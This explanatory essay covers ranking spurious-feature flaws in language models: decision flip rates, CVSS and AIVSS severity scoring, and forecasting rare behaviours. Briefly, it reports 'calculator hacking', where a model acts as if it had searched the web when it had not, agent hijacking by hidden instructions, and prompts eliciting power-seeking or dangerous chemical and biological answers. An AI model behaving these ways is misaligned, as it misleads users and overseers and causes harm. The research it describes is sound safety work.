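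If someone can profit from a feature, f can also rise. An applicant who mentions a religion affects only one loan decision, but a drug company could pay to place an advertisement next to thousands of medical questions.

An influence that the model leaves out of its stated reasoning is dangerous mainly because it can go unnoticed for longer. A loan officer who reads in the model's reasoning that religion counted against an applicant can overrule the decision. If nobody reads the reasoning, a stated influence does just as much damage, so removing stated influences from the list does not rank findings by harm.

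Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that effects can compound when a model works as an agent. Suppose an applicant must pass three screening steps, with a 50% chance of passing each one, or 53.7% with a favoured feature. The chance of passing all three is 12.5% without the feature and 15.5% with it, so a relative advantage of 7% at each step becomes 24% overall. After ten steps, the favoured applicant is about twice as likely to get through. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally biased.

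A flaw in a reward model deserves extra weight because, as Fein and colleagues note, training can pass it on to language models. A bias also deserves more weight when more models share it. Someone rejected by one lender can usually apply to another, but this won't help if both lenders' models react to the same feature.

### Are the most common flips the most harmful?

*When Names Change Verdicts* compares three kinds of feature across ten areas of decision-making. Its program, ICE-Guard, has 3,000 short cases, each in two versions, with 100 cases for each kind of feature in each area. *Demographic* edits change a name or another sign of identity. *Authority* edits change a credential, such as attributing a finding to a community college instead of Harvard. *Framing* edits state the same fact differently, such as "95% of patients survive" and "5% of patients die".

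Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, made the decisions in February 2026. The table shows the share of pairs on which the decision flipped.

| Edit | Average over ten areas | Finance | Hiring | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 5.8% | 22.6% | 10.9% | 2.8% |
| Framing | 5.0% | 20.4% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| Demographic | 2.2% | 4.7% | 2.7% | 3.7% |

The researchers conclude that the field has focused too narrowly on demographics. The averages only weakly support this, because finance accounts for much of the difference. Without finance, the averages fall to 3.9% for authority, 3.3% for framing and 1.9% for demographic edits.

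Noise is a bigger problem, because changing only punctuation or a single synonym flipped about 5% of decisions, as many as framing edits did and more than demographic edits did. Only three of the 30 combinations of area and edit have a 95% confidence interval entirely above 5%: authority in finance, framing in finance and authority in hiring. The samples were also much smaller than 3,000 cases suggests. Each model judged ten cases per combination, so each figure for a single area comes from about 110 pairs.

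Even a reliable ranking of findings by flip rate would not rank them by harm. Some of the authority flips may be reasonable. In one finance case, a share's "strong buy" rating comes from JP Morgan's top analyst in the first version and from a retail investor's blog in the second. A careful investor might well trust the analyst more. Framing flips are harder to defend, because the two versions state the same fact.

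Demographic flips are rarer, but they can disadvantage the same people repeatedly, and in hiring and lending they may be illegal. The demographic rate was the highest of the three in criminal justice, where a decision can send someone to prison. But that was only about four flips compared with three and two, so the difference could easily be chance. Flip rates also don't show whether the changes favour one group.

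The researchers also built 300 cases from COMPAS, a set of real US criminal records, and tested GPT-5.2 on them. Its decision flipped on 7.5% of demographic pairs, 14% of authority pairs and 16% of framing pairs, though the last two figures come from only 50 pairs each. A 7.5% flip rate in sentencing could still do more harm than a 20% flip rate in stock recommendations.

A team might also give priority to flaws that are easy to fix. In ICE-Guard's fix, the model only extracts facts from the case, and a fixed rule then makes the decision. This removed every flip in hiring and cut Kimi-K2.5's overall flip rate from 5.5% to zero, but GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7% to 6.2%. In education, the share of decisions flipped by framing edits rose from zero to 16.3%. Teams therefore need to test a fix separately in each area.

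### Severity scores in software security

Software companies also have more known flaws than they can fix at once. They usually rely on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The score starts with *base metrics*, which describe the flaw itself. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that some of these rate how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, including whether the attacker needs special privileges or a user's cooperation. Others rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and in any other systems the attack reaches.

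FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* uses a base score to measure severity. It adds metrics for current threats and for the setting in which an organisation uses the software. If nobody fills these in, the score is based on the worst case. Rapid7 (2023) warns against using the base score alone to assess risk.

Most organisations concentrate on the CVSS base score, according to Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*. More than half of the 25,000 or so flaws disclosed in 2022 had a base score of high or critical, so the score alone did little to narrow the list. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026) cites studies that found that only a small fraction of exploited flaws had received the right priority at first, and that roughly half of real-world exploits appeared before the flaw had a score.

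CVSS is also a poor fit for spurious features. A model's preference for formal English in loan applications leaks no data, alters no files and takes no system offline, so it would score very low on the impact metrics. The exploitability metrics fit better because they cover who can trigger the flaw and what that person needs.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has adapted CVSS to AI agents in a scheme called AIVSS, now at version 0.8. According to Spektion, a security company, AIVSS combines the CVSS score of a known software flaw with a score for the agent's risks, a multiplier for current threats and a factor for existing safeguards. Its ten core risks include the misuse of tools and the manipulation of an agent's goals. AIVSS would suit a hidden instruction that hijacks an agent, but a loan model's reaction to informal English has no CVSS score to start from.

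Scoring AI flaws also requires raters. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied CVSS and other schemes to 56 attacks on language models, averaging ratings from three language models. Averaging reduces random error but does not correct a misjudgement that all three models share.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addresses the step before ranking, which is getting people outside the company to report flaws. It proposes a standard report form, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared system for sending reports to every developer whose models may have the same flaw. The form would make ranking easier if it recorded the effect size, the task and who can insert the feature.

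### Estimating how often a behaviour will occur

A realistic estimate of frequency requires prompts from real users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and earlier OpenAI models, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. A language model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

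Across three releases, most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the measured rate was 35.2. Most large errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system, not from changes in what users asked.

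Outside researchers can use WildChat, the public collection of conversations from which CHIVE took most of its prompts. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. Researchers could also estimate f by counting how many WildChat conversations contain a given feature, although the collection dates from 2023 and 2024 and contains few formal decisions, such as those on loan applications.

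Simulation works poorly for very rare behaviours. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. It can still happen after release because users send far more prompts, and more varied ones, than testers do (*PosteriorBench*, 2026).

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of rare behaviours by extrapolating from a small test. It measures each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour. A prompt that looks safe in one trial can still have a small chance of producing the behaviour. If the behaviour is an exact piece of text, researchers can calculate this probability directly from the model's word probabilities. For broader behaviours, they have to sample many responses and count how many show the behaviour.

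Most of the risk usually comes from the worst prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for large n

−log(−log Q(n)) ≈ c + d log n,

where c and d are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest values in their test and extend it to larger n.

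Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the formula predicts the same proportional fall each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The exponent would shrink to 4.5 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore produce the behaviour about once in 2,400 responses, compared with once in a million for the worst of 1,000.

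A deployment can also be risky without any especially bad prompt. If p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of n prompts, the chance of at least one bad response is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

For a million prompts with a probability of one in a million each, this is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the sampled prompts.

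They also wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave the model different jobs and personalities, then forecast how many would lead it to choose a misaligned action in multiple-choice questions, such as seeking power. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

Researchers could rank a feature by forecasting how often rare failures would occur with and without it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that small changes to a prompt can alter the probability of a harmful response. A feature with little effect on average could therefore still matter for rare failures. But the forecast assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, so it does not cover an attacker who learns which wording works.

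Eshra and colleagues' program, RareTrap, estimates the probability of increasingly severe behaviour. It draws random prompts, keeps those with the worst responses, searches nearby for others at least as bad, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth in each of three rounds, and a fifth of the final prompts exceed the chosen severity limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002. The method can work with as few as 200 responses, but its prompts are random strings of tokens, and the researchers have tried it only on overlong and repetitive answers. They recommend using the results to compare models, not to predict what users will see.

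### A worked ranking

Take two influences from earlier experiments: the 3.7-point effect of religion on loan approvals and the 12.6-point effect of drug advertisements. Suppose that models make a million decisions, that 5% of them involve the religious feature and 1% the ad, and that the effects are as large in real use as in the experiments. (The two shares are invented.) If every changed decision does equal harm, the totals are

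religion: 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.037 = 1,850 changed decisions,

drug ad: 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.126 = 1,260 changed decisions.

The religious feature ranks first although its effect is less than a third as large. This order depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. The table's last row reflects the finding that the ads mostly moved models between acceptable treatments.

| Assumption | Religion | Drug ad |
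|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,850 | 1,260 |
| A seller places the ad in 5% of prompts | 1,850 | 6,300 |
| A seller places the ad in every prompt | 1,850 | 126,000 |
| Ad in 5% of prompts, but a changed drug choice does a tenth of the harm of a changed loan decision | 1,850 | 630 (weighted for harm) |

If a seller can insert the ad at will, it has to appear in only about 1.5% of prompts to overtake the religious feature. The seller could also choose the products and models for which ads work best, so the effect size would rise along with the frequency.

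Measurement error could also change the order. The illustrative loan data used earlier to explain McNemar's test gave an interval of 2.2 to 5.2 points for an effect of 3.7. That is between 1,100 and 2,600 changed loan decisions, which includes the 1,260 for the ad. The ranking in the first row is therefore uncertain even if both invented shares are right.

### The case against a single score

A single score helps a team with forty findings decide where to start, and a formula makes people write down their assumptions. But the calculation above needed a number for the harm of a changed drug choice relative to a changed loan decision, and no experiment on the model can provide that number.

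Scoring schemes often avoid such numbers by using ratings like low, medium and high, but these ratings are hard to combine. OWASP's document includes a caveat about ordinal scales, on which only the order of the numbers has meaning. Suppose finding A has high harm and low frequency, while finding B is medium on both. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, multiplying the ratings gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 4. If they count as 1, 3 and 10, A scores 10 and B scores 9, so the ranking reverses even though both findings have the same ratings as before.

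A total also doesn't show who is harmed. A thousand wrong rejections spread randomly across all applicants are different from a thousand that all fall on one religious group. Where the law forbids a kind of discrimination, a lender can't excuse it by pointing to a low score.

Different organisations also need different rankings from the same findings. A hospital may care most about text that outsiders can insert, while a developer choosing training data may care most about flaws in the reward model. A better record would keep the components separate, as CVSS does when it publishes a string of the ratings behind each score. For a spurious feature, the record could include these items:

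- the effect size, its confidence interval and the noise measured on unchanged prompts
- the task and the models tested
- the estimated frequency in real prompts and the source of that estimate
- who can insert the feature
- how often the stated reasoning cites it.

One finding clearly outranks another if it is more serious on at least one criterion and no less serious on any other. Wang and colleagues apply the same idea when they use a Pareto frontier to select candidates. All other comparisons require a judgement about which criteria matter more, which each organisation can make for its own use of the model.

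Findings that could lead to a catastrophe need a separate list. Ranking them by expected harm means multiplying an enormous harm by a tiny, poorly known probability. The result could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and an underestimate would put the finding near the bottom of the queue. A developer could instead set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe and investigate any feature that might push the model above it, however small the feature's average effect.
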